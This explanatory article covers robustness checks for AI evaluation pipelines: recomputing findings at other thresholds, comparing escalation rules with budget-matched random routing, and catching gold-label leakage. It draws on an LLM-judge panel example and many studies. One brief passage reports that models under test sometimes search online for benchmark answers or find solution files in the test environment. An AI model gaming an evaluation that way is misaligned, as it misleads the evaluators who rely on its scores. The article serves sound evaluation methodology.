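# Robustness checks for evaluation pipelines: threshold sensitivity, budget-matched random routing and leakage from gold labels

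## Evaluation pipelines and three ways their results mislead

An evaluation pipeline is the series of steps that turns an AI system's raw outputs into a reported score. The outputs may be exam answers, document summaries or code, and the score may be a percentage correct or a ranking of several systems. Companies use these scores to choose between models, and researchers use them to argue that one method works better than another. Each step involves a choice, and some choices can produce a result that does not reflect the system's performance. Robustness checks look for such results. The three covered here are recomputing the finding at other cut-offs, comparing a rule that spends money selectively with random spending of the same amount, and checking whether correct answers have leaked into a step that should work without them.

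### From output to score

In the simplest pipeline, described in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an AI system receives an input and grading logic measures the success of its output. The grader can be a person, another language model, or code that compares the output with an expected string. A language model in that role is an *LLM judge*, and several together are a *judge panel*. LLM judges can grade free text that a string comparison can't, and they cost much less than people, but they also make mistakes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group of government AI institutes, recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators compare a judge's verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample.

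A judge often returns a grade, such as seven out of ten or two votes out of three. A *threshold* is the cut-off that turns the grade into a decision such as accept or reject. Some pipelines then add *routing*, deciding item by item which model or check handles it. *Escalation* is routing to a more expensive option, such as a human expert, a larger model, or the same judge with a *reference*. A reference is a text, such as an evidence passage, that the judge can check the output against. A routing rule's *budget* is the most it may use, which evaluators count in items, calls, references or money.

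The last step compares the results with *gold labels*, the answers or verdicts that the pipeline treats as correct when it computes the score. Gold labels are easy to confuse with references. Suppose a claim says that the film Pacific Rim came out on July 14, 2013, when the true date is July 12. A reference for this claim is a sentence with the right date, while the gold label is the verdict "false". A judge may read the reference, since reading evidence is part of checking facts, but a judge that saw the gold label could copy the verdict without checking the claim.

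For a pipeline that accepts or rejects items, the comparison yields a *false-accept rate*, the share of wrong items that the pipeline accepts, and a *true-accept rate*, the share of correct items that it accepts. Neither rate means much alone. For example, a pipeline that rejects everything has a perfect false-accept rate but a true-accept rate of zero. Evaluators should also keep the *calibration set*, on which they set thresholds and rules, separate from the *test set*, which they use only to measure results.

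### JuryProbe, a panel of three judges

The *JuryProbe* pipeline (Zhou and Lin, 2026) has all of these parts and is the recurring example below. It accepts or rejects short factual claims. Its panel consists of three small language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Each model receives only the claim and outputs "true" or "false", and the panel accepts the claim when at least two of the three outputs are "true".

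Using three different models as judges is cheap, and their agreement is stronger evidence if they make their mistakes independently. If each judge misses 40 percent of false claims and the misses are independent, all three will miss only 6.4 percent of false claims (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they tend to miss the same claims, unanimous mistakes are much more common.

There is a fair amount of evidence that LLM judges tend to err on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority label from 100 human annotators as the gold label for each. When the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $r$, their votes carry about as much information as $n/(1+(n-1)r)$ independent votes. For nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18 votes. Unanimous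 verdicts were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with the 99.99 percent expected from independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found correlated errors in stronger models too. It tested judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that were each 91 to 93 percent accurate on pairs of responses. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

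JuryProbe measures this shared blindness before choosing how to handle it. Zhou and Lin took true claims from FEVER, a public fact-checking dataset, and made false ones by changing a detail. They changed a date, count or quantity in the Number family and a name in the Entity family. Each family has 300 clean and 300 corrupted claims. All three judges accepted the Pacific Rim claim, which is one of the corrupted ones.

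For each family, the two researchers made ten random splits, each with 150 clean and 150 corrupted claims in the calibration set and the other 300 claims in the test set. The pipeline uses the corrupted calibration claims to compute how strongly the judges' misses correlate, and how many times more often all three judges miss the same claim than they would if their misses were independent. It also runs a permutation test, which shuffles each judge's misses across the claims to estimate how likely that many unanimous misses would be by chance. The panel counts as high-risk if all three statistics meet fixed thresholds (a correlation above 0.15, a ratio above 1.5 and a p-value below 0.05).

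What happens on the test set depends on that label. If the panel is high-risk, every claim that it accepts goes back to the same three judges, this time with a trusted reference, and their new majority vote decides. Claims that the panel rejected stay rejected. If the panel is not high-risk, all of its original decisions stand and the pipeline buys no references. The panel was high-risk in all ten splits of both families, with these average results on the test sets:

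| Family | Policy | False-accept rate | True-accept rate | Judge calls with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Panel alone | 0.427 | 0.581 | 0 |
| Number | JuryProbe | 0.000 | 0.581 | 454 |
| Number | Reference for every claim | 0.000 | 1.000 | 900 |
| Entity | Panel alone | 0.119 | 0.639 | 0 |
| Entity | JuryProbe | 0.000 | 0.639 | 341 |
| Entity | Reference for every claim | 0.000 | 1.000 | 900 |

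The number of calls depends on the accept rates. In the Number family, the panel accepts about 64 of the 150 corrupted claims and 87 of the 150 clean ones. Three judges reread each of these roughly 151 claims, which takes about 454 calls. JuryProbe therefore removes every false accept with about half the calls needed to check every claim. However, it never rechecks the 42 percent of clean claims that the panel wrongly rejected at the start.

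Zhou and Lin point out that when the panel is high-risk, JuryProbe makes the same decisions as a simple rule that sends every accepted claim for checking without measuring risk. Any improvement in those cases therefore comes from the rule, and the risk measurement only determines whether it applies. On a control family in which each corrupted claim contradicts itself, the panel was not high-risk in any of the ten splits, so the rule stayed off.

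The two-vote majority is also a threshold. If the panel alone needs all three votes to accept a Number claim, its false-accept rate falls from 0.427 to 0.201, but its true-accept rate also falls, from 0.581 to 0.273. Under either rule the panel accepts about 1.36 clean claims for every corrupted one, so with the stricter threshold it accepts fewer of both but is no better at telling them apart.

### Three questions to put to a result

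A finding can mislead if another reasonable threshold would change it. Suppose an LLM judge grades 1,000 answers from each of two chatbots on a scale of one to ten, and the evaluator counts seven or more as a pass. Chatbot A looks better, with 620 passes to chatbot B's 550. But with a pass mark of eight, A passes 400 times and B 470, and with a pass mark of six, A passes 740 times and B 780. A leads at seven only because 220 of its answers scored exactly seven, compared with 80 of B's. Unless something about the task makes seven the right pass mark, the finding that A is better depends on an arbitrary choice. A *threshold sweep* recomputes the finding at many thresholds to see where it holds. Zhou and Lin ran one on two of the cut-offs used to classify a panel as high-risk.

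A routing rule can raise accuracy just by sending more questions to a better model, even if it is no good at choosing which ones. Suppose a cheap model answers 70 percent of questions correctly and an expensive one answers 90 percent correctly. A company has 1,000 questions and uses a rule meant to send the hard ones to the expensive model. The rule sends it 500, overall accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent, and the company concludes that the rule works. But if the 500 questions had been chosen at random, the cheap model would be expected to get 350 right and the expensive one 450, which is also 80 percent. The result is therefore no evidence that the rule can find hard questions. So the second question is whether spending the same budget at random would do as well. A baseline called *budget-matched random routing* tests this by sending randomly chosen items to the costlier option, at the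 same total cost, and comparing the results. JuryProbe's evaluation includes a baseline of this kind.

The last problem is *oracle leakage*, in which gold-label information reaches a step that should work without it and inflates the score. Suppose that an automated fact-checker works through 2,000 claims and returns no verdict on 400 of them because of time-outs. It is right on 1,200 of the other 1,600, or 75 percent. The scoring script needs a verdict in every row, so a programmer has it fill the blanks from the nearest complete column, which happens to hold the gold labels. All 400 blanks now count as correct, and the reported accuracy is 80 percent. Filling in a missing verdict or value, whether with an estimate, a default or a label, is called *imputation*. It can be harmless, but here it has the same effect as letting an *oracle*, an imaginary decision-maker that knows the gold label,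 decide the 400 missing verdicts.

Answers can leak into an evaluation even when its script is written carefully. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models under test sometimes search for benchmark answers online or find solution files in the testing environment. Careful researchers can also introduce leakage themselves, as Zhou and Lin did when they reported a figure that came from gold labels instead of actual verdicts, which they then had to correct.

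### Why a confidence interval misses all three faults

Statistical significance deals with a different problem, *sampling error*, which arises because a different set of items would have given a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats an evaluation's questions as a random draw from a larger imaginary population and recommends reporting the standard error next to each score. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent items, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and a 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of $p$.

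For the Number panel's false-accept rate of 0.427 on 150 corrupted claims, the formula gives a standard error of 0.040 and an interval from about 0.35 to 0.51. Zhou and Lin print a smaller figure, 0.029, beside that rate. This is the standard deviation across ten splits of the same 300 corrupted claims, so it reflects how much the result depends on how the claims are halved. Fresh claims would add more variation. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across all similar questions. The interval for the latter is wider, and evaluators often don't specify which they mean.

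Results from a panel of judges can also mislead if every vote is treated as an independent observation. Ten judges who each vote on 100 pairs of responses produce 1,000 votes, but far fewer than 1,000 independent observations. When Hossain and colleagues analysed one such set of votes, counting every vote separately gave a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual significance cut-off of 1.96, while counting each pair once gave 1.52. In up to 28 percent of their comparisons, only the analysis that counted every vote separately found a significant difference.

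An evaluator can get all of this right and still report any of the three faults, because the calculation takes the pipeline's choices as given. The invented examples make this easy to verify:

- At a pass mark of seven, chatbot A leads by 7 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about 3 to 11. At a pass mark of eight, B leads by 7 points, with the same interval. Both results are significant, and they contradict each other.
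- The 10-point gain from the routing rule has an interval of roughly 6 to 14 points, even if one treats the accuracies before and after as coming from separate samples. The gain is real. It just owes nothing to the rule.
- The fact-checker's 80 percent has an interval from 78.2 to 81.8, which excludes the 75 percent that it scored on the claims it actually judged. With ten times as many claims and the same script, the interval would be narrower still and just as wrong.

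Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the 95 percent in a 95 percent confidence interval describes how often such intervals contain the true value if every assumption behind them is correct. One assumption is that nobody used the results to decide which analyses to present. An evaluator who tries several pass marks and reports the most flattering one violates that assumption, and readers can't detect this from the interval itself.

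More data can make a confidence interval less likely to contain the true value. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had LLM judges score matches from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two AI responses is better. He treated the average over three judges and five prompt wordings as the true value, then computed ordinary 95 percent intervals from a single judge with a single prompt. The intervals contained the true value reasonably often at 100 matches but only 78 percent of the time at 2,000, because the extra matches had narrowed them around the average for a single judge and prompt.

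Messing's remedy is to vary the judge and the prompt and include that variation in the interval, which brought coverage back to 95 percent or more. The same idea could plausibly extend to thresholds, and a threshold sweep is a simpler step in that direction. Averaging over judges and prompts does not remove the error from leakage, however, because a script that fills blanks with gold labels raises the score under all of them.

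## Choosing a threshold without using the test answers

An evaluator who sets a threshold after seeing the test results uses the gold labels twice, once to choose the rule and once to grade it. The grade then tends to come out too high, even though no gold label ever enters the pipeline's inputs. The remedy is to choose the threshold on the calibration set, in four steps:

1. Decide what the threshold is for, such as the lowest total cost or a false-accept rate of 1 percent, and find the value that achieves this on the calibration set.
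2. Write down the value, the date, the reason for it and the items used to choose it.
3. Freeze it, so that nobody changes it in response to the test results.
4. Apply it once to the test set and report whatever comes out.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this for content moderation. Their system estimates the probability that a language model has judged an item correctly, and sends the item to a human reviewer if that probability is below a threshold. They set aside 20 percent of the training data, tried thresholds from 0.35 to 0.70 on it, and kept the one with the lowest total penalty, where a human review counted about 0.64 times as much as a missed error. They then applied that threshold unchanged to the test set. The calibration set doesn't need to be large. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026) uses 100 items to set thresholds and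 800 others to measure results.

The first step matters because different goals can require very different thresholds. *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (2026) compares a default threshold of 0.5 with one tuned by cross-validation, for models that decide which videos belong in a dataset. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, tuning raised precision, the share of kept videos that were suitable, from 0.199 to 0.286. It also cut recall, the share of suitable videos the model kept, from 0.935 to 0.604. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, rose only from 0.328 to 0.388. Someone who mainly wants to avoid losing suitable videos should prefer the default, and an evaluator who hasn't named a goal in advance can present either threshold as the better one.

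Researchers can also choose a threshold to meet a target error rate. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) sets the threshold of a detector for machine-written text to give a false-positive rate of 1 percent. On four test sets, the actual rate was between 0.80 and 1.30 percent.

Readers usually have to take the evaluator's word that they froze the threshold before running the test. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) provides a cryptographic digest of the file that holds the threshold, a short string that changes if anyone edits the file. Readers can use the digest to check whether the file has changed, but it can prove when the threshold was frozen only if the evaluator posts it publicly before running the test.

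Chen's study also shows why the test should happen only once. Chen tried to tell whether two AI services run models from the same family by comparing how many tokens each service counts in the same 30 texts. A threshold of 0.725 correctly separated all 12 calibration pairs. Of the 12 test pairs, six returned usable data, and the threshold missed two of the four same-family pairs among them. Chen attributes the misses mainly to the calibration pairs, which lacked some of the ways models in one family can differ. He could now pick a threshold or method that handles the missed pairs better, but he points out that he would need new pairs to test it.

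### Why the best threshold on the test set looks too good

Suppose an LLM judge scores ten answers, five correct and five wrong, and its scores are unrelated to correctness. From the lowest score to the highest, the answers are wrong, wrong, correct, wrong, correct, correct, wrong, correct, wrong, correct. Accepting every answer gives five right decisions out of ten. Rejecting the two lowest-scoring answers gives seven, and no other threshold gives more. An evaluator who picks that threshold will report 70 percent accuracy, but on new answers with the same mix of correct and wrong, the judge will be right only about half the time at any threshold.

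This sample isn't especially lucky. Five correct and five wrong answers can come in 252 orders, and the best threshold gets 65.3 percent right on average across all of them. The measured accuracy at each threshold is the true accuracy plus some sampling error, and choosing the highest figure favours thresholds whose error happens to be positive. For a useless judge with $n$ correct and $n$ wrong answers and no tied scores, the expected excess over 50 percent is

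$$\frac{1}{4n}\left(\frac{4^n}{\binom{2n}{n}}-1\right)$$

| Answers in the test set | True accuracy | Expected accuracy at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 65.3% |
| 100 | 50% | 55.8% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 51.9% |

The bias grows as the test set shrinks, because each measured accuracy has more sampling error, and as the evaluator tries more thresholds. With 100 answers, there are 101 distinct thresholds. If the evaluator compares only two of them, one that accepts every answer and one that rejects the lower-scoring half, the better one is expected to score 52.0 percent, compared with 55.8 percent for the best of all 101. Trying fifty times as many thresholds makes the bias only about three times as large, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same answers.

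For a judge that works, the bias should be smaller, because thresholds far from the best one are too inaccurate to win by luck.

### How large the bias is in real data

Medical researchers have measured this bias directly. A screening questionnaire is much like a judge that gives grades, since a cut-off turns a patient's score into a positive or negative result. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) combined 100 studies of a common depression questionnaire, covering 44,503 people, of whom 4,541 had major depression.

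The researchers treated this pool as the whole population. The best cut-off in it was 8 points, which gave a sensitivity (the share of depressed people with a positive result) of 80.4 percent and a specificity (the share of other people with a negative one) of 82.0 percent. They then drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes. In each sample, they chose the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, and compared its accuracy in that sample with the population figures. The table gives the average overstatement in percentage points:

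| People per sample | Sensitivity, cut-off chosen in the sample | Specificity, cut-off chosen in the sample | Sensitivity, cut-off fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| 200 | 4.9 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

Fixing the cut-off in advance removed nearly all of the bias. The chosen cut-offs were also unstable, ranging from 2 to 21 in samples of 100 people and equalling 8 in only 17 percent of those samples. Sensitivity is affected most, partly because only one person in ten had depression, so a sample of 100 contains about ten cases. AI evaluations with rare failures have the same problem. A test set of 1,000 answers with 30 wrong ones is a small sample for estimating the false-accept rate.

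If anything, these figures overstate how well the chosen cut-offs perform. They compare the reported accuracy with that of the best cut-off in the population, but a clinic that adopts a sample's cut-off gets that cut-off's accuracy, which is usually lower than the population's best. Clinics may well face this choice. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, in which 76 percent found a best cut-off that differed from the standard one. In 40 percent of those, the researchers recommended their own cut-off for their population, although chance alone can produce such differences.

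*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares a threshold tuned on all the gold labels with one that was not. Three small language models each answered the same 300 questions, and a human annotator labelled the 900 answers as hallucinated or not. The researchers then tested whether software could produce the same labels by comparing each answer with a short reference answer and calling it hallucinated if the similarity was below a threshold. They measured similarity with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share, and with BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words.

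For each model's answers, they tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one that agreed best with all 300 human labels. They also ran a 3-fold cross-validation, which divides the answers into three parts, chooses a threshold on two of them and applies it to the third. After three rounds, every answer has a label from a threshold chosen without it. The table shows agreement with the human labels as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

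| Measure | Model that wrote the answers | Tuned on all labels | Cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Llama-3-8B | 0.403 | 0.353 |
| ROUGE-L | Gemma-2-9B | 0.483 | 0.473 |
| ROUGE-L | Mistral-7B | 0.412 | 0.385 |
| BERTScore | Llama-3-8B | 0.387 | 0.318 |
| BERTScore | Gemma-2-9B | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| BERTScore | Mistral-7B | 0.415 | 0.394 |

Tuning on all the labels raised kappa by 0.03 on average and by 0.07 at most. Even with that gain, both measures remain far below the kappa of 0.808 between two human annotators. But the gain could easily reverse a comparison between similar methods. On the Llama answers, ROUGE-L is ahead of BERTScore in both columns, yet BERTScore tuned on all the labels (0.387) would beat cross-validated ROUGE-L (0.353).

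Cross-validation is useful when there are too few labels for a separate calibration set. Each round may choose a different threshold, so the result measures the procedure for choosing a threshold rather than any single threshold. Related items, such as several answers to the same question, should stay in the same fold. Otherwise, the threshold is tuned on near-copies of the items used to test it.

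### Borrowed and default thresholds

A threshold from an earlier paper or a software default avoids this bias, but it may be a poor fit. Valjakka and colleagues found that earlier papers on hallucination detection used different ROUGE-L thresholds for counting an answer as correct. Qiu and Miikkulainen required a similarity above 0.3, while Duan and colleagues used 0.5, as did Chao Chen and colleagues. Yin and colleagues used 0.5 for their main results and repeated the analysis at 0.3. These cut-offs determine the labels used to grade hallucination detectors, so the same detector can get a different score under each.

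On the 900 answers that Valjakka and colleagues collected, the best ROUGE-L thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below any of these. The best threshold was lowest for Mistral-7B, which wrote longer answers, so the higher cut-offs may suit shorter ones. The researchers also tried a model that estimates the probability that the reference answer supports the given answer. The usual threshold of 0.5 did even worse here, with a kappa of at most 0.053. At 0.01, the best threshold for all three sets of answers, kappa was between 0.217 and 0.395, but that threshold was tuned on all the labels.

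A few labelled items are often enough to correct a bad default threshold, but they can also add noise to a good one. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests Jev, a commercial model that estimates the probability that an AI system's response shows a given failure, such as flattery or deception. Across 31 benchmarks, the median F1 was 0.706 at the default threshold of 0.5, 0.793 with a threshold fitted to ten labelled items, and 0.822 with a cross-validated threshold. Most of the gain came from benchmarks with unvalidated labels. Where the labels followed mechanically from a known answer or came from a scorer that researchers had checked against human judgements, the default did as well as the cross-validated threshold, and fitting to ten items lowered F1 by 0.025.

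The same bias affects any choice an evaluator makes using the test set. Guo and colleagues wrote many versions of the question put to Jev, chose the best version on one set of items and measured it on another. Specific wording improved the model's ranking of failures above other responses by 0.006, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Choosing the wording on the evaluation items would have inflated the measured gain by 0.008, which is more than the real gain.

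### Where JuryProbe's three constants came from

The three cut-offs that classify a JuryProbe panel as high-risk are also thresholds: 0.15 for the correlation, 1.5 for the ratio of actual to expected unanimous misses, and 0.05 for the p-value. The pipeline computes the correlation from $e_{ij}$, which is 1 if judge $j$ accepts corrupted claim $i$ and 0 if it rejects the claim. It takes the Pearson correlation between these values for each pair of judges, then averages over the three pairs. The result is 1 if the judges miss exactly the same claims and about 0 if they miss claims independently.

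The ratio, or *lift*, is

$$L = \frac{q_{\text{obs}}}{p_1\,p_2\,p_3}$$

Here $q_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of corrupted claims that all three judges accept, and $p_j$ is the share that judge $j$ accepts. In the Number family, all three judges accepted 58 of the 300 corrupted claims, for a lift of 2.69. If the judges had made their mistakes independently at the same individual rates, all three would have accepted about 22 of the same claims. When judges rarely miss anything, a few shared misses can make the lift very large. In the Attribute family, a single unanimous miss among 296 claims produced a lift of 54.55.

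Zhou and Lin state that they chose the three constants from diagnostics on the Number family and froze them on June 9, 2026, before evaluating the pipeline on held-out claims. This makes Number the development family, so the panel's high-risk label there is not an independent test of the constants. The other seven families count as out of sample. With the constants unchanged, the number of splits in which the panel was high-risk was:

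- ten out of ten for Entity and for SciFact, a set of scientific claims;
- eight out of ten for Attribute, for FEVER-Refutes (false claims written for the FEVER benchmark) and for CREAK, a set of commonsense claims;
- six out of ten for Obvious-Number, a control meant to be borderline;
- zero out of ten for Self-Contained Contradiction, the control with claims that contradict themselves.

Only the constants are tested out of sample here. The pipeline still computes the correlation, lift and p-value from each family's own labelled calibration claims. Zhou and Lin made the Entity claims from the same dataset as the Number claims and in much the same way. SciFact and CREAK come from other sources, so their results are better evidence than the Entity results that the constants carry over.

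The provenance statement gives the date, the data and the stage of the work, which is more than most papers offer, but it doesn't explain why the correlation must exceed 0.15 rather than, say, 0.10. The choice matters for borderline panels, such as the two Attribute splits that were not high-risk, where the correlations were 0.083 and 0.119. The constants also aren't tied to a particular error rate, so, as Zhou and Lin acknowledge, a user can't choose an acceptable false-accept rate and get constants that guarantee it.

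### A frozen threshold does not freeze the budget

If a threshold decides which items to escalate, the cost depends on how many items fall on each side of it, and this can change while the threshold stays the same. Yoo, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Efficient Evaluation for Reliable Patent Claim Generation*, present ACE, a pipeline that checks whether patent claims are properly drafted. A small model estimates the probability $p$ that a claim is valid, and the pipeline computes the entropy of that estimate:

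$$U = -\left[\,p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

Entropy is zero when $p$ is zero or one and highest when $p$ is one half. Claims with entropy above about 0.0762 go to a much larger model. With natural logarithms, the small model's answer is used only if the model gives it a probability of at least about 98.5 percent.

On test data with equal numbers of valid and invalid claims, ACE escalated 20.3 percent of them. In a simulation with nine valid claims for every invalid one, it escalated only 8.2 percent, and the estimated cost per million claims fell from $1,247 to about $600. If the two sets differ only in their mix, these rates reveal how often ACE escalates each kind of claim. Let $v$ be the escalation rate for valid claims and $w$ the rate for invalid ones:

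$$0.5v + 0.5w = 0.203 \qquad\qquad 0.9v + 0.1w = 0.082$$

The solution is $v \approx 0.052$ and $w \approx 0.354$, so ACE escalates about 5 percent of valid claims and 35 percent of invalid ones. If four out of five claims were invalid, the same threshold would escalate about 29 percent of all claims, so a company that had budgeted for 20 percent would overspend by almost half.

The alternative is to fix the share of items to escalate and let the threshold move. Yoo, Xu and Cao did this when they tested ACE on 204 real claims that the US patent office had rejected. They kept the escalation share at 20 percent, which sent about 40 claims to the larger model. Since all 204 claims were invalid, the old threshold would have escalated roughly 70 if these claims resembled the artificial ones. The researchers describe the threshold as transferring without recalibration, but they carried over the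 share instead. Fixing the share is legitimate and needs no gold labels, but the pipeline must score the whole batch before it can decide which claims to escalate.

Yoo and colleagues do not say which part of their data they used to choose the 20 percent share, so readers can't rule out that the test labels influenced the choice. Their cross-validation is somewhat reassuring because the best share stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of 20 percent in all five folds.

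A frozen threshold can also lose accuracy when the mix of correct and wrong items changes. *HalluScan* (2026) applied thresholds for detecting hallucinations across subject areas whose hallucination rates differed by a factor of 37. On open-domain questions, a threshold chosen on similar questions had an F1 of 0.82, while one from the area with the fewest hallucinations had an F1 of 0.41. An evaluator should therefore report the mix in both the calibration set and the test set. For a routing rule, the evaluator should also report the share of test items that the rule actually escalated, because a random baseline has to match that share rather than the one planned during calibration.

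## Testing whether a finding survives other thresholds

Freezing a threshold stops an evaluator from tuning it to the test set, but the finding may still depend on the value chosen. In the invented chatbot comparison, an evaluator who froze the pass mark at seven would honestly report that A leads, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that A is the better chatbot, because the lead reverses at eight. A threshold sweep can expose this dependence if it covers the other thresholds the evaluator could reasonably have chosen.

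### How to run a sweep

1. Write down the claim in a form that could turn out to be false, such as "A passes more often than B".
2. List every cut-off that the claim depends on.
3. Set a defensible range for each cut-off before seeing results at other values.
4. Recompute the claim from stored scores at each value in the range, or at each combination of values if there are several cut-offs.
5. Report where the claim fails as well as how often it holds.

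Some cut-offs are easy to leave off the list in step 2 because they are part of a metric's definition. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) studied judges that score another system's decision about whether two database entries describe the same thing. They reversed the decision shown to the judge and counted how often the judge's score moved by more than 2 points on a 0-to-10 scale. It did so for 53 to 99 percent of pairs, depending on the judge and the data. A cut-off of 1 or 3 points could give quite different percentages. The researchers also report the average size of the shift, which needs no cut-off.

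A range in step 3 is defensible if a competent evaluator who hadn't seen the results might have picked any value in it. Published thresholds, software defaults and the neighbouring marks on a grading scale are reasonable candidates. The claim can hardly fail if the range is too narrow, but a range that is too wide will make it fail at thresholds nobody would use, such as a pass mark of one, where both chatbots pass every time.

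Step 4 can reuse the judge's grades if the pipeline saved them. If it saved only "pass" and "fail", the evaluator has to run the judge again. The evaluator can run the sweep on the test set as long as the main result still comes from the frozen threshold. Switching to a threshold that looks better in the sweep brings back the bias that freezing was meant to remove.

### Levels, signs, rankings and classifications

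What counts as failure depends on the kind of claim. A level, such as "A passes 62 percent of the time", changes at almost any other pass mark. "A passes more often than B" is a claim about the sign of a difference, which can stay the same even when both pass rates change a lot. A ranking combines many such comparisons. A yes/no classification, such as "this panel is high-risk", compares a measured quantity with a further cut-off, so it can change when the quantity has hardly changed.

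Kang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Perception or Prejudice?* that changing the thresholds for success changed models' scores but mostly preserved their ranking. They tested 27 models on 1,104 short videos of people speaking. For each video, a model rates five personality traits, explains its ratings and answers multiple-choice questions about the person's behaviour. The main measure is the share of videos on which the model succeeds at all three tasks. By default, it must get at least half the ratings and half the questions right, and an LLM judge must score its explanation at least 7 out of 10. The researchers also tried cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.6 for the ratings and the questions, and 6 and 8 for the explanation, making 27 combinations in all.

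The model ranking at each combination correlated with the default ranking at between 0.925 and 1.000. The top three proprietary models and the top three open ones stayed the same in 21 of the 27 combinations. All six changes came at the strictest judge cut-off, where the best model's success rate fell from 33.5 percent to about 4.7 percent.

A rank correlation of 0.925 leaves room for a fair amount of movement. If $d_i$ is the number of places that model $i$ moves and $n$ is the number of models, then without ties

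$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For 27 models, a correlation of 0.925 means that the squared changes in rank add up to about 246, or about 9 per model, so a typical model moves three places. Some of the movement at the strictest cut-off may be sampling error. A success rate of 4.7 percent is only about 52 videos, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, and most models score lower.

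Kang and colleagues stated their criteria for stability before their results, which few evaluators do. They required a rank correlation of at least 0.9, an unchanged top three, and unchanged signs for the gaps between open and proprietary models. The top three changes in six of the nine combinations with the strictest judge cut-off. The signs of the gaps can't change, because the gaps come from average scores that don't depend on any of the three cut-offs. Their headline figure, that 51 percent of correct ratings lack support from observed behaviour, depends on two of the cut-offs. They recomputed it when they varied the cut-offs but give results only for the three-task success rate.

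Classifications tend to be more fragile than rankings. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, had 54 LLM judges and three human annotators per item score the same 1,994 answers. For each judge they computed the average kappa with the humans, $\kappa_{\text{LLM}}$, and compared it with the kappas between pairs of humans:

$$z=\frac{\kappa_{\text{LLM}}-\mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

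A judge is "human-like" if $z$ lies between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is above 1. In either case, its scores must also have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. The researchers then varied the cut-off for $z$:

| Cut-off for z | Human-like judges | Super-consistent judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 6 |
| 1.0 | 23 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 29 | 0 |
| 1.96 | 33 | 0 |

The number of human-like judges had to rise, since any judge within half a standard deviation of the human average is also within one. The disappearance of the super-consistent judges is more informative. The four have z-scores of 1.45, 1.43, 1.34 and 1.01, and the next judge has 0.90, so exactly four qualify only if the cut-off is between about 0.90 and 1.01, and none qualify if it is 1.45 or higher. Han and colleagues take this as support for a cut-off of 1, because looser cut-offs no longer separate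 super-consistent judges from human-like ones. But they assume the distinction is worth keeping, which a sweep should test.

The order of the judges by z-score is the same at every cut-off, and a reader can use it without any labels. But the differences are small. The top judge has a kappa of 0.813, and the one closest to the human average has 0.780. The standard deviation in the formula also comes from only three pairs of humans. The correlation cut-off stayed at 0.80 throughout the sweep, although eight of the 36 judges that met it had correlations between 0.800 and 0.818.

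### When a rate moves by definition

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, tested whether ten models can assess the risk of bias in clinical trials. A model gives a verdict and quotes the text that supports it, and the researchers measure the overlap $J$ between its quotation and an expert's on a scale from 0 to 1. With a cut-off $\tau$ for good evidence, they define two error rates:

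$$\text{blind-guess rate}=P(\text{correct and } J<\tau)$$

$$\text{reasoning-failure rate}=P(\text{incorrect}\mid J\ge\tau)$$

For Gemini 3 Flash, the blind-guess rate rose from 3.1 percent at a cut-off of 0.1 to 46.5 percent at 0.9. It could not have fallen, because a higher cut-off only adds items to the count. The difference means that 43.4 percent of the model's verdicts were correct and had an overlap between 0.1 and 0.9, so whether they count as blind guesses depends entirely on the cut-off. Changing the cut-off doesn't change any model's evidence or answers, so the rise alone doesn't support Huang and colleagues' interpretation that models rely more on what they learned in training when they lack evidence.

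This example also shows why the range of cut-offs matters. The rate was 46.28 percent at the default cut-off of 0.8, so it would have appeared almost perfectly stable in a sweep from 0.8 to 0.9.

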